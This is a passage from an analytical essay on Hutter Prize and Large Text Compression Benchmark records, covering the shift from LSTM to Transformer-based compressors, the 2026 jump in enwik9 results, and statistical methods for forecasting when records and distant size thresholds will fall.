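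Because the decompressor repeats this learning, version 3 of nncp can have a network of 199 million parameters and a decompressor of only 197,491 bytes. Decompression takes as long as compression because it has to repeat the whole training run with identical rounding errors.

nncp used LSTM networks in 2019. The better of two versions reached 119.4 million bytes that November, 3% behind cmix, and took 13 days to decompress. Switching to a Transformer on a graphics card brought it to 114.4 million in January 2021. Bellard's own total had fallen by 4.2%, but the record fell by only 1.3%, because cmix had been ahead of him. A new architecture has to make up the lead of the old one before it shows in a list of records at all.

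His next gains followed quickly. Version 2.1, which Mahoney describes as the same code with a larger model and slightly different settings, cut the compressed size by another 1.8%. Version 3 ran three times faster after a rewrite, which left room for later versions that were slower but compressed better.

Architecture was only part of the reason. The result for Knoll's tensorflow-compress, an LSTM program, fell from 159.8 million bytes in July 2020 to 113.6 million in August 2022, after two years of tuning and a move to stronger graphics processors. The 2022 result was smaller than that of the first record-setting Transformer, from early 2021.

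The ranking also depended on file size. The lead changed on enwik9 but not on enwik8, so anyone tracking only the smaller file would have missed it. On enwik8, the older approach was still 2% ahead in March 2026, with cmix v21 producing 14,623,723 bytes and nncp v3.2 producing 14,915,298. A network that starts with no knowledge predicts poorly until it has read a lot of text, and that early period makes up more of a smaller file. Version 3 of nncp was 1.9% better than version 2.1 on enwik9 but 1.2% worse on enwik8.

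### The lag from invention to record

Machine-learning researchers had tested both architectures on enwik8 earlier, scoring them on text held back from training. In 2013 Alex Graves reported 1.67 bpc for a stack of LSTM layers with fixed weights, and 1.33 when the network kept learning during the test, as a compressor's model does. Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues reached 1.06 in August 2018 with a 64-layer Transformer. In January 2019 Transformer-XL, which carries information over from earlier passages, reached 0.99. These scores are not comparable with the totals above, but they show when each architecture had proved effective on this text.

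Researchers at Google published the Transformer in June 2017. Fourteen months later, Al-Rfou and colleagues reported its first strong results on held-out enwik8. It first set a record on the LTCB about three years and seven months after publication, more than two years after the enwik8 results.

Transformers took much longer to reach the prize list. In 2024 fx2-cmix used a language model to sort the articles, but only in advance, and no winning program up to then needed a Transformer to run. The first winner to contain one was probably Vladimir Ivanov's fx2-cmix-T in July 2026, nine years after the Transformer was invented. Its design is inferred here from its name and from a statement by Tufa Labs, Tommy He's employer, about the programs now at the top of the LTCB.

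The LSTM took even longer to be adopted. It dates from 1997 and entered a leading program in 2016, ten years after the benchmark began. Two architectures are too few for an average, but the record did not improve soon after publication in either case. Someone first had to make the method run in days on a machine they had access to and learn from a single pass through the file. For the prize list, it also had to work without a graphics processor.

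Forecasters can use the lag as a warning period. In early 2019, anyone who followed the machine-learning literature could see a method that predicted Wikipedia text unusually well and had not yet reached the LTCB. The date would have been hard to predict, because Bellard's LSTM version was still behind cmix at the end of that year, and a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were too slow.

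### The break of 2026

nncp v3.2 was still first in the table of 25 March 2026. By 7 September it was not. The first version of tufazip, at 105.98 MB, entered in second place that day, although it was smaller than nncp, so some other program must already have led. fx2-cmix-T is a likely candidate, since it is dated 24 July and totals 100.4 million bytes by the prize's count. The standing time of nncp v3.2 in the table above is a range for this reason.

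In the 73 days to the update of 19 November, at least eleven more programs passed tufazip, even though it had improved to 105.39 MB. Tom's Hardware compares four of the entries:

| Program | Total size | Hardware | Compression | Decompression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.35 MB | 4 cores of an AMD Epyc 7B13 processor | 49.2 hours | 49.3 hours |
| tufazip v2 | 105.39 MB | two Nvidia B200 graphics processors | 7.3 days | 7.5 days |
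| DNA-4 | 105.55 MB | Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card | 19.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| nncp v3.2 | 107.26 MB | Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card | 67.2 hours | 66.3 hours |

cmix-neif 2.0 is 16.7% smaller than nncp v3.2. It corresponds to 0.715 bpc. The whole descent from durilca'kingsize in 2009 to nncp v3.2 in 2023 was 16.1%, so the step of 2026 was larger than everything in the table above put together.

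Better neural networks alone do not account for it. Its author describes tufazip as the smallest entry whose only predictor is a neural network. It came three years after nncp v3.2 and used far stronger hardware, but improved on it by just 1.7%. The starter network that He stores in the package has two layers, which the program copies to fill twelve. If the starter was the only change between his two versions, it reduced the compressed text by about 4.9 MB but took up 4.33 MB itself, a net saving of about 0.6 MB.

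His other experiments point to diminishing returns. Tom's Hardware reports that a network of 267 million parameters did slightly worse on enwik9 than one of 188 million. On enwik8, the gains from larger networks levelled off at about 77 million parameters. Enwik9's billion bytes seem to be too little text for a network that starts almost from nothing to benefit from being much larger. tufazip also retrains on text it has already processed, and widening that window from 15 to 35 million tokens shrank the compressed text by 1.21% but required 40% more computation. A vocabulary of 4,000 tokens worked better than 8,000 or 16,000.

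DNA-4 appears to use the bytes differently. Its compression time, which includes training, is more than seven times its decompression time. This would be impossible if the decompressor had to repeat the training, so the trained weights must be in the package. DNA-4 came within 0.2% of tufazip on a single consumer graphics card.

According to Tufa Labs, all twelve programs above tufazip mix a Transformer with hand-built models. A Transformer is good at grammar and subject matter. Exact repeats of long strings are easier for a model that looks up where the string occurred before, and a hand-built model can track which column of a table comes next without having to learn what a table is. For each bit, the mixer described earlier gives more weight to whichever source has recently predicted well in that context.

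The programs can also combine the models before the mixer. *cmix-obias*, the prize winner of 19 July, still uses an LSTM, but it shifts that network's output towards the forecast of a partial-matching model, with a fixed strength of 0.15. The programs built on Transformers may have similar connections. Tom's Hardware does not explain how cmix-neif works, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the Transformer, the mixing or better preparation of the text. AI coding tools may have sped up the work on all three.

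The evidence for the new totals is uneven. Mahoney lists results that he has not checked, and Tom's Hardware names nobody who has independently unpacked the cmix-neif archive. Among the leaders of March 2026, third-placed fx2-cmix was the best program that had been tested by someone other than its authors. Mahoney unpacked it on his laptop and Bowery on a rented machine. For the later break, fx2-cmix-T has the most reliable figure, because the prize organisers run an entry before paying. Its total is 6.4% below that of nncp v3.2, even though the prize also counts the size of the compressor. A large break therefore did happen, but the last eleven million bytes of the reduction depend on Mahoney's listing being correct.

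### How large the jumps were

A step of 17% sounds large, but whether it is depends on the usual pace. One way to measure it is to ask how many years the preceding trend would have needed for the same reduction. If the record falls from A to B, and had been falling at a steady proportional rate g per year, then

years gained = ln(A / B) / g

The logarithm makes successive steps add up correctly. For small changes, g is close to the annual percentage reduction.

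Between cmix v2 in May 2014 and cmix v18 in August 2019, the record fell by 1.7% a year. The first Transformer record, nncp v2, gained the equivalent of 0.8 years of progress at that rate. Because cmix v18 had stood for 1.4 years by then, the record was still behind the trend. Each of Bellard's next three releases, ending with nncp v3.1, gained about another year. Together, the four releases gained 3.8 years of progress in the five months from January to June 2021, so the new architecture produced a jump even though no single release did.

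For cmix-neif the answer depends heavily on the choice of trend:

| Trend measured over | Annual reduction | Years gained by cmix-neif 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 to October 2023 | 1.8% | 10 |
| May 2014 to March 2026 | 1.4% | 13 |
| June 2021 to March 2026 | 0.25% | 72 |

The last row exaggerates the jump because it compares it only with the very slow progress between nncp v3.1 and the spring of 2026, a period singled out because it fell between two bursts. The longer periods include both bursts and lulls, so their 10 to 13 years are the better estimate. The part of the jump that the prize organisers have checked, down to fx2-cmix-T, gains 3.7 years on the trend to October 2023.

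In November 2026, cmix-neif 2.0 was about seven years ahead of the 2014–2023 trend. Its improvement over nncp v3.2 was equal to about ten years of progress at the trend rate, but three of those years had already passed, and the trend would have cut the total by about 5% in that time.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI development, used a similar measure in a 2020 study of discontinuous progress in history. It examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The compression break was modest by that standard. Because the study looked for extreme cases, its count is little help in estimating how often a trend gains five or ten years at once. A jump of that size is enough to bring a distant file-size threshold within reach.

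Between May 2014 and November 2026, the LTCB had one jump worth at least ten years of progress at its trend rate. With a lower bar of three years, and with related releases counted together, it had two. That suggests one jump every six to twelve years, though the evidence is very thin. On the prize list, the 7.5% gain from fx2-cmix-T was worth nearly eight years of that list's trend, but it is probably part of the same wave of Transformer hybrids rather than an independent case.

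### Whether the rules shut out modern AI

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay published on the writer Gwern Branwen's website before the autumn results, argues that the prize measures progress at the wrong scale. It accepts that counting the program's size is an elegant defence against cheating, but points out that modern AI improves through very large models trained on very large collections of text. According to the essay, a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte makes up for its added size only after compressing about 800 TB of text.

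On enwik9 the same saving leaves room for only 1.25 MB of extra model, too little for any ordinary language model. According to the essay, the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and the rise of nncp on the LTCB is a hint of what happens once organisers relax the limits on hardware.

The essay's proposed replacement would stop counting model size in the score. Contestants would submit frozen programs, and organisers would score them on later changes to Wikipedia, which nobody could have copied into a model. Every entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions, so that the score measured only what the entrant added. The essay compares this to context mixing. However, replacing the fixed file would end the long series of comparable results that makes enwik9 useful to forecasters.

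Bowery sees the small corpus differently. When he announced the fx-cmix award in 2024, he pointed out that prize winners had been predicting the next token since 2006, long before this was fashionable, and that the rules don't confine anyone to that method. He wrote that scientists are free to go over their data repeatedly and compress it into a model. Later in the same discussion he stressed the quality of data over its quantity. He cited a new paper on Transformers trained far beyond the point of memorising their examples, in which the absolute size of the training data had little effect on how fast generalisation improved. He also recalled that Hutter had valued Wikipedia for its unusually good text.

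If he is right about data, a limit on hardware does the contest little harm, because researchers can look for better ways to learn from one gigabyte on an ordinary processor. The limit also keeps the prize from going to whoever can rent the most machines. Without it, a larger network and a longer run might win with no new idea, as nncp v2.1 nearly did.

The 2026 results count against the claim that the rules, almost by their nature, exclude modern methods. fx2-cmix-T won the prize without a graphics processor and within 10 GB of memory, and its total is 4.7% smaller than tufazip's, which ran on two Nvidia B200s for a week. The leader in November ran on four processor cores. If Tufa Labs' statement is accurate, Transformers are now standard at the top of a list where every byte of the program counts toward the total.

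However, these networks are not the kind of Transformer meant in the essay. They are small or learn nearly everything from the file itself, and He's experiments showed no benefit from making his much larger. Gwern's criticism stands on that point, because a contest on one gigabyte of text does not reward scale. Scale may also help less on this file than one would expect. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict enwik9, and measured 0.664 bpc without counting the model's size. That is about 83 MB, only 7% less than cmix-neif's 89.35 MB, and the model would take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla was at a disadvantage because it processed the text in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes and could not learn from one piece to the next, which is what the programs on the LTCB do best.

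## Estimating the rate at which records fall

A record rate is the number of records divided by the time in which somebody could have set one. If the rate has stayed roughly constant, it gives the probability of a new record in any given period. Most errors in the calculation come from choosing which days to count.

### Records divided by observed time

A forecaster who read the prize page on 27 June 2026, before the organisers had recognised any of that summer's entries, would have found eight completed standing times across the two files, totalling 6,131 days. fx2-cmix seemed to have stood for another 662 days. Eight records falling in 6,793 days is a rate of 0.43 a year.

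At that rate the chance of a record on any one day is about 0.12%, and the chance that 365 days in a row pass without one is 0.9988 multiplied by itself 365 times, or about 65%. With ever shorter periods in place of days, the calculation becomes

P(at least one record within t years) = 1 − exp(−r × t)

where r is the rate per year. For twelve months it gives 35%.

The total of 6,793 days wrongly omits the 839 days that phda9 stood as the last enwik8 record. It also wrongly includes 367 days when the two baselines existed but nobody could yet win a prize for beating them. With both corrections, the observed time is the age of the contest, counted from 6 August 2006, because from then on there was always exactly one record to beat.

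| Time counted | Rate on 27 June 2026 (8 records) | Chance in 12 months | Rate on 30 October 2026 (11 records) | Chance in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed intervals only | 0.48 | 38% | 0.59 | 45% |
| With the current open interval | 0.43 | 35% | 0.58 | 44% |
| With phda9's 839 days as well | 0.38 | 32% | 0.52 | 40% |
| Without the 367 days before the contests opened | 0.40 | 33% | 0.54 | 42% |

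The bottom row is the best of the four. The three records of the summer raised its estimate from 33% to 42%.

The choice of date for a record hardly affects these figures. Dating fx2-cmix from its award, for example, moves five weeks from one interval to the next and leaves the total unchanged. The definition of a record matters more. Under the Hutter Prize rules, committee members cannot win money, but an entry from one of them still lowers the size that others have to beat. Questions about the next award and the next record could therefore resolve differently.

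The same calculation works for the LTCB. From cmix v2 in May 2014 to Mahoney's table of 25 March 2026, the top result improved 21 more times in 11.8 years, or 1.8 times a year, which gives an 83% chance of a new record within twelve months. But the leading program changed only three times, or 0.25 times a year, which gives a 22% chance of a new leader. Using the rate of new records to forecast a new leader would have made a forecaster far too confident.

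### Why open intervals count

An open interval contains no record, so it is tempting to leave it out until it ends. But it is evidence that the record survived for that long. If records fall at a constant rate r, the probability density of a completed interval of length x is r × exp(−rx), and the probability that an open interval has reached length x is exp(−rx). Multiplying these together for the whole list gives

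rⁿ × exp(−rT)

where n is the number of records and T is all the observed time, open intervals included. The expression is largest when r = n/T, so this is the rate under which the observed list is most probable.

Dropping an open interval removes time from T but no record from n, so it raises the estimated rate. In June 2026 the error would have been a few percentage points, but on 3 November 2017, the day before phda9's date, it would have been much larger. The completed intervals of 185, 231 and 740 days give a rate of 0.95 records a year and a 61% chance of a new record within twelve months. decomp8's record had by then stood for 3,086 days, and including that open interval lowers the rate to 0.26 and the chance to 23%. A forecaster who used only completed intervals would have given the same 61% every year that decomp8's record stood.

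Long intervals are also more likely to be open at any given moment, so a count that omits open intervals leaves out a disproportionate number of long ones.

A smaller error arises when people look up a list because a record has just made the news. If the count always stops on the day of a record, n/T is on average n/(n − 1) times the true rate, which makes it 10% too high with eleven records.

### What the median hides

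The median of 464 days for the eight standing times up to September 2024 describes how long a record lasts from the day it is set. Forecasters usually make their forecasts when the record has already stood for a while, and they are more likely to do so during a long interval than a short one.

On a random date within those 6,131 days, the average wait for the next record was

(185² + 231² + … + 214²) / (2 × 6,131) = 925 days

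The squares appear because a longer interval contains more of the possible dates, and the average wait from those dates, half the interval's length, is also longer. Half of all the dates fell while decomp8 held the record, and their mean wait was 1,544 days, compared with 297 days for the rest. For 39% of the dates, no record came within two years, a larger share than a typical record life of 464 days would suggest.

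The three quick records of 2026 widen the gap between the median interval and the mean wait from a random date. With eleven completed intervals, the median falls by half, to 231 days, while the mean wait falls only from 925 to 863 days.

If the rate r were constant, none of this would affect the forecast, because the expected wait for the next record would be 1/r from any date, however long the current record had stood.

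### Uncertainty about the rate itself

Eleven records do not determine a rate precisely. The usual remedy is to treat r as unknown, begin with a broad range of possible rates, and let the records narrow it. For counts of events the convenient starting point is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

r^(a−1) × exp(−br)

The numbers a and b behave like a records seen in b years before the real data arrived. Multiplying by rⁿ × exp(−rT) gives another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b. A common choice for someone with little prior knowledge is a = 1/2 and b = 0, which adds half an imaginary record and no time. Averaging exp(−rt) over the result gives

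P(no record in t years) = (T / (T + t))^(n + 1/2)

On 30 October 2026, n was 11 and T was 20.2 years. Under the gamma version, the chance of no record in the next year was (20.2 / 21.2)^11.5, or 57%, so the chance of at least one was 43%. The fixed rate gave almost the same result, 42%. For ten years without a record, the gamma version gives 1.0%, more than double the fixed rate's 0.4%, because it allows for the true rate being well below the estimate.

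The same distribution puts the rate between 0.32 and 0.87 a year with 90% probability, so the one-year chance could be anywhere from 28% to 58%, even assuming the rate has been constant for twenty years. On the June data the range was 20% to 50%. These ranges are too wide to justify quoting the forecast to a tenth of a percentage point.

With eleven records, the choice of *a* matters little. Setting *a* to 0 or 1 instead of 1/2 changes the one-year chance to 41% or 44%, respectively.

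### Gott's rule and when to use it

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist, proposed in 1993 a way to estimate how long something will last when its present age is the only thing known about it. Suppose somebody comes across it at a random moment of its life. The fraction of the life already past is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If its age is T, it lasts at least another t exactly when that fraction is at most T/(T + t), so

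P(it lasts another t) = T / (T + t)

This has the form of the gamma formula with an exponent of 1, between the 1/2 for a list with no records yet and the 3/2 for a list with one. The method roughly reduces to this formula when there is almost no data.

On 27 June 2026, when fx2-cmix's record was 662 days old, the rule gave it a 36% chance of falling within a year. This was very close to the 35% from the record rate, but only by luck. For fx2-cmix-T, the rule gives 99.7% on the day after the record's date and 79% on 30 October, when the record was 98 days old and nothing else had changed. The 99.7% figure is absurd because a forecaster who looks at a record on its second day has not arrived at a random moment. Both figures are poor because they ignore twenty years of other records.

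Gott's rule is defensible when no comparable list exists, nobody knows whether the relevant timescale is weeks or decades, and the reason for asking has nothing to do with the record's age. The enwik9 contest in February 2021 nearly met these conditions for anyone who thought enwik8 was irrelevant and had not noticed that Hutter was easing the target. The contest had run for a year without a winner, so the rule gave a 50% chance of one in the following year. The gamma formula with n = 0 gave 29%, so reasonable methods can differ widely when there are no records to count. The first winner, starlit, is dated 99 days after the forecast date, but one case is not enough to choose between the two methods.

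### Whether the rate is constant

Even when records fall at a constant rate, the intervals between them vary widely. In theory they follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The eight intervals to September 2024 have a mean of 766 days and a standard deviation of 974, so they vary more than expected, but with only eight intervals that could easily happen by chance.

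decomp8 offers a sharper test. It accounts for 50.3% of the completed time. If n intervals come from a constant rate, the chance that the longest takes up at least a share x of the total is

n × (1 − x)^(n−1)

for any x of one half or more. With eight intervals this is 6%. An 8-year gap in such a list is therefore surprising without being incredible.

The busy period of 2023 and 2024 is even weaker evidence of a change of pace. Those two years had three prize records, or 1.5 a year, while the nine years from 2009 to 2017 had two, or 0.22 a year. The difference is sevenfold, but somebody chose those years after seeing the list. If eight records are scattered at random over ten two-year blocks, at least one block gets three or more in 36% of cases.

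In June 2026, a forecaster could say that the rate was probably between 0.2 and 0.7 records a year, and could rule out a steady record every few months. Eight intervals were too few to tell whether the pace had doubled since the move to enwik9. The enwik9 contest had produced four of the eight records in 32% of the time, but even if the rate had never changed, there was a 23% chance that at least four of the eight would fall in that period.

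The summer of 2026 is much harder to reconcile with a constant rate. At 0.40 records a year, the chance that two more records follow within 28 days of a new one is about one in 2,100. Any record on the list could have started such a run, so the chance of at least one somewhere on the list is about one in 200.

Records cluster because entrants can build on each other's code. *cmix-obias* is a fork of cmix-lex, which had only just taken the record, so the two records were not independent events. When code is public, several people can be only weeks from the next 1% at the same time. The 30-day rule for an author's own entries also hides some clusters, so the underlying progress is probably even more uneven than the record dates indicate.

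The rate could also change with a record's age, for instance because an old record has already withstood many attempts. The prize list shows little sign of this. Counting the two baselines, twelve records could be followed for a full year, and contestants beat six of them within that year. Two of the other six fell in their second year, and two more fell early in their third. Of the last two, phda9 was retired during its third year, and decomp8 lasted beyond its third. These numbers are too small to support any adjustment for age.

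The choice of file makes a larger difference. The enwik8 contest produced four records in 13.5 years, or 0.30 a year, and the enwik9 contest produced seven in 6.7 years, or 1.05 a year. The enwik8 rate gives a 26% chance of at least one record in the year after 30 October 2026, and the enwik9 rate gives 65%. There are good reasons to prefer the enwik9 rate, since that contest has the prize money, the public code and the smaller winning steps. But three of its seven records came within four weeks, so the rate rests on less evidence than seven independent records would provide.

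One compromise is to give the older contest half weight, counting half of its records and half of its time. Then n = 9 and T = 13.5 years, and the gamma formula gives 49%. The half weight is a judgement, and a forecaster who uses it should say so, but it is better than treating the two contests as alike or discarding two thirds of the history.

### What the mathematics of records predicts

The simplest model of how often records fall treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution, like annual rainfall in a stable climate. The best of the first n attempts is then equally likely to be any of them, so attempt n is a record with probability 1/n. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) gives the expected number of records after n attempts as about ln(n) + 0.58, for any continuous distribution. A hundred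 attempts should produce about five records and a thousand between seven and eight.

Records of this kind become rarer and rarer. After n attempts, the chance that the next m bring no record is

n / (n + m)

which is Gott's formula again, with the age of the whole contest in place of the age of the current record. If people had made attempts at an even pace since August 2006, the chance of a record in the year from October 2026 would have been only 5%. The second half of the contest would have produced 0.7 records on average. It produced eight, against three in the first half.

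With steady improvement the outcome is different. In the linear drift model, which Ballerini and Resnick introduced in 1985 for sports records in improving populations, attempt n has the value

Xₙ = Yₙ + c × n

where the Y's are independent draws from one distribution and c is the improvement per attempt. Ballerini and Resnick showed that the record rate no longer falls to zero but settles at a constant, provided c is positive and the distribution has a finite mean. For one bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, the formula is exact:

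P(attempt n is a record) = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

With a drift of c = 0.1, about one thirteenth of the distribution's standard deviation, the probability that an attempt sets a record is 15% at the tenth attempt and then levels off at 9.5%. Without drift, it would be 10% at the tenth attempt and 1% at the hundredth. Even slow improvement therefore eventually determines how often records fall, and it does so sooner when the attempts are less scattered around the trend.

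Compression looks much more like the case with drift. The enwik8 page of the Hutter Prize lists 14 programs, including the baseline, each with a smaller result than all those before it. Franke and colleagues point out that N independent draws fall in perfect order with probability 1/N!, which for 14 is about one in 87 billion. This test is not quite fair, because nobody submits a program they know is worse than the record, so the list leaves out unsuccessful attempts made on contestants' own machines.

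Those invisible attempts could also explain a constant record rate without drift. If the total number of attempts kept doubling at regular intervals, independent draws would produce 0.7 new records per doubling. But it would take about 90,000 independent attempts to expect the first entry and eleven further records. Contestants' small tests might add up to that number, but they aren't independent, because contestants test changes to the same few programs and keep the better ones, which amounts to drift.

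The drift model has its own weakness. It assumes that attempts scatter around a trend that does not depend on the record, so after an exceptional result, contestants would have to wait for the trend to catch up. At about 1% a year, the pace from 2019 to 2024, that would take more than seven years after the 7.46% step of fx2-cmix-T. But when the code is public, the next contestant can start from that result, and the wait need not be longer than usual. On the LTCB, Bellard followed his first Transformer record with a larger improvement 34 days later, and the much smaller cmix-neif 2.0 was on the list within four months of fx2-cmix-T. After a jump, the rate of records therefore seems a better guide than the distance from the old trend.

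The minimum step also limits how often prize records can fall. *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* (2020) covers records that must clear a fixed margin. If the best attainable total shrinks by 1% a year and each prize record must cut at least 1%, records can fall at most about once a year in the long run. A faster sequence, like that of 2026, requires faster progress or a stock of unsubmitted improvements.

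Theory is less helpful on clustering. In simulations with several distributions, Franke and colleagues found that under drift, a record tends to make another on the next attempt less likely. The effect vanishes for the Gumbel distribution and fades as the drift grows. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (Wergen, Franke and Krug, 2011) later reported both positive and negative correlations, depending on how the distribution's extreme values behave. None of these models includes contestants reading each other's code, which is the most likely cause of the clusters on the prize list.

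### Counting windows

A forecaster can check the result without a formula by dividing the past into periods as long as the one in question and counting how many contained a record. Participants in a forecasting workshop did this for the computing power used in the largest AI training runs. They counted five two-year windows between 2012 and 2018. The maximum at least doubled in four of them, grew tenfold in three, and grew 32-fold in one or two, depending on how one reads the chart.

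The participants were forecasting whether a two-year interval without a doubling would occur by 2024. One of them asked whether they should be counting longer periods that contained such an interval, and the objection was sound. One two-year window in five without a doubling suggests a 20% chance for a single window. At that rate, the chance of at least one such window in two separate windows is 36%, and it is higher still because the question lets the interval start on any date. Three participants nevertheless ended with estimates of 14%, 20% and 25%. The five windows also overlapped, since only three separate two-year periods fit into six years, so the count provided less evidence than it seemed to.

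Six of the nineteen calendar years from 2007 to 2025 (32%) contained a Hutter Prize record. The share is also 32% when counted over twelve-month windows starting on every day of the contest, so it does not depend on where the calendar year begins. This second count covers the 7,025 windows that had ended by 30 October 2026. Consecutive windows overlap almost completely, so together they are no more informative than about nineteen separate years.

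The most recent windows can look empty when they are not, because recognising a record takes time. The year to 27 June 2026 looked empty until the organisers recognised cmix-lex. The workshop had a worse version of this problem because, as its participants noted, most large training runs became public only one to three years afterwards.

Window counting gives 32% where the record rate gave 42%, because the records are clustered. Three records in one month raise the average rate as much as three records in three different years, but they fall within far fewer windows. The LTCB shows the same pattern. Its rate implied an 83% chance of a new first place within a year, but only 68% of the dates between May 2014 and March 2025 were followed by one within a year. When records come in bursts, a forecaster estimating the chance of at least one record should adjust the rate-based figure towards the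 window count. The average rate is the better guide to the number of records over several years, since every record in a burst counts.

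## From the next record to a distant threshold

The record rate gives the chance that a record will be broken. The chance that the record will reach a given size also depends on how much it is broken by. The two chances are almost equal for a size just below the present record, but they can differ enormously for a size several improvements away.

### A threshold one step away

According to the Hutter Prize page on 27 June 2026, a winning entry had to be smaller than 109,685,197 bytes, 1% less than fx2-cmix. The chance of crossing that threshold within a year was therefore the chance of a new prize record, which was 33% at the rate for the whole contest. The gamma formula gives 48% if we count only the enwik9 years, which had four records in 6.3 years.

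The LTCB has no minimum improvement for a new record, so a record can fall short of even a nearby threshold. Of the 22 records from cmix v2 to nncp v3.2, nine cut the total by 1% or more. In March 2026, the chance of a new record within a year was 83%, and the chance of a single record that cut the total by at least 1% was 53%. Several smaller cuts can add up to 1%, so the chance of crossing a threshold 1% away within a year was between 53% and 83%.

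### Counting the records needed

For a distant threshold, the forecaster first needs to know how many ordinary records would cover the distance. With a log step defined as ln(old size / new size), so that successive steps add up, the calculation is

distance = ln(present size / threshold)

records needed = distance / mean log step

On 27 June 2026, the record under prize rules was fx2-cmix's 110,793,128 bytes, a log distance of ln(1.1079) = 0.1025 from the 100,000,000-byte threshold. The four enwik9 awards up to then had log steps of 0.0114, 0.0104, 0.0139 and 0.0160, with a mean of 0.0129. Dividing the distance by that mean gives 7.9, or about eight records, and eight average steps would have ended at 99.91 million bytes. Reaching the threshold would have taken eleven records if every winner had only just cleared the 1% minimum, and seven if every winner had matched fx2-cmix's improvement.

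The number of records divided by the record rate gives a time. Here the choice of reference class can cause a mistake that is easy to miss:

| Record rate from | Steps from | Records needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| both files (0.40 a year) | enwik9 | 8 | 20 |
| enwik9 (0.63 a year) | enwik9 | 8 | 13 |
| both files (0.40 a year) | both files | 4 | 10 |

The top row combines the old contest's long waits between records with the new contest's small steps. Records on enwik8 were rare, but the average step was 4.4%. A forecast that uses the old waits therefore has to use the old steps too, as the bottom row does. The middle row leaves out both, and it is the best of the three for this question because the prize money, the file and probably the minimum step all changed between the contests.

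The calculation also assumes that the size of a step doesn't depend on the wait before it. In the enwik9 list of June 2026, the two longest waits ended in the two smallest steps, those of starlit and fast cmix, and the two shortest waits ended in the two largest. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they give no reason to expect larger steps after longer waits, as might happen if improvements piled up in the meantime.

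### A range for the date

Thirteen years is an average, and the forecaster needs a distribution around it. If records fall at a constant rate r, the time until the eighth one follows a gamma distribution, and the chance that it has come by time t is

1 − exp(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)⁷/7!)

The sum covers every number of records that falls short of eight, from zero to seven. At 0.63 records a year, the eighth record has a 10% chance of coming within 7.4 years, a 50% chance within 12.2 years and a 90% chance within 18.7 years. Counted from June 2026, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from late 2033 to early 2045.

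Resampling the past serves the same purpose without assuming a particular shape for the waits or a fixed size for the steps. Each of a few thousand runs draws one past interval at random and moves the clock forward by that much, then draws one past step at random and subtracts it from the distance to the threshold. The run repeats these draws until no distance remains, then records the date.

When the draw selects the open interval of fx2-cmix, it adds 662 days but leaves the remaining distance to the threshold unchanged. Leaving this interval out would shorten the average time per record from 580 days to 414.

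There are only four steps to draw from, so one can compute every combination instead of sampling. Eight records are enough to cross the threshold in 54% of combinations, and nine are enough in 99%. If the intervals between records are drawn as well, the crossing is about 9 to 18 years away with 80% probability, with a median of 13 years. This agrees well with the result from the gamma distribution.

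Both ranges are too narrow because they treat the average pace since 2020 as known, when it is estimated from only four records. Replacing the single rate of 0.63 with the whole range of plausible rates from the previous section's method widens the 80% range to between 5.5 and 26 years. The effect is greatest in the tails. With ordinary steps, the chance of reaching 100 million bytes within five years rises from 1% at a fixed rate to 6% at an uncertain one, because the true pace might be two or three times the observed pace.

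### Adding jumps

All these calculations build the future from steps of 1 to 2%. A jump can cover the whole distance at once. Suppose that jumps large enough to cross the threshold arrive at a rate of j per year, and let F(t) be the chance that ordinary steps have crossed it by time t. The threshold survives only if no such jump has come, which has probability exp(−jt), and the ordinary steps have also fallen short. If the two are independent,

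P(crossed by t) = 1 − exp(−jt) × (1 − F(t))

For 100 million bytes under prize rules, starting in June 2026 and using the uncertain rate for F, this gives:

| Jumps per year (j) | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6% | 36% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 15% | 48% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 27% | 61% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 43% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 65% | 91% | 99.6% |

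Over two years, almost all of the probability of crossing the threshold comes from jumps. Over twenty years, ordinary steps would probably reach it anyway, so the choice of j matters much less.

The distance matters in the same way as the time allowed. These are the chances of crossing other thresholds within five years of June 2026:

| Threshold (bytes) | No jumps | j = 0.02 | j = 0.05 | j = 0.1 |
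|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109,685,197 | 93% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| 105,000,000 | 35% | 41% | 49% | 60% |
| 100,000,000 | 6% | 15% | 27% | 43% |
| 90,000,000 | under 0.1% | 10% | 22% | 39% |

A forecaster could ignore jumps when forecasting the nearest threshold, but the forecast for the farthest depends only on jumps, so estimating the record rate carefully would not improve it.

The bottom row overstates the chance of crossing the far threshold, because larger jumps are rarer and j should therefore fall as the distance grows. The log distance from fx2-cmix to 90 million bytes is 0.208, and even the step from nncp v3.2 to cmix-neif 2.0 on the LTCB was only 0.183. Each threshold needs its own j, estimated from jumps at least as large as the distance to it.

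In June 2026, there had been no 10% jump on the LTCB in the twelve years since cmix v2. Adding half an imaginary event, as in the previous section, gives a j of about 0.04, or one jump in 25 years, and a 23% chance of reaching 100 million bytes by mid-2031. By November there had been one such jump, which raises the estimate of j to 0.12. Because one event can triple j, a forecaster should report the chance of reaching the threshold for several values of j.

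The formula also leaves out jumps that cover only part of the distance. fx2-cmix-T's step of 7.46% would have taken the record three quarters of the way from fx2-cmix to 100 million bytes. A resampling program accounts for such jumps if the steps it draws from include jumps of various sizes.

### What the summer of 2026 did to the forecast

In the four weeks after 27 June, three records, instead of the expected eight, covered 96% of the distance to 100 million bytes. Most of the reduction came from fx2-cmix-T.

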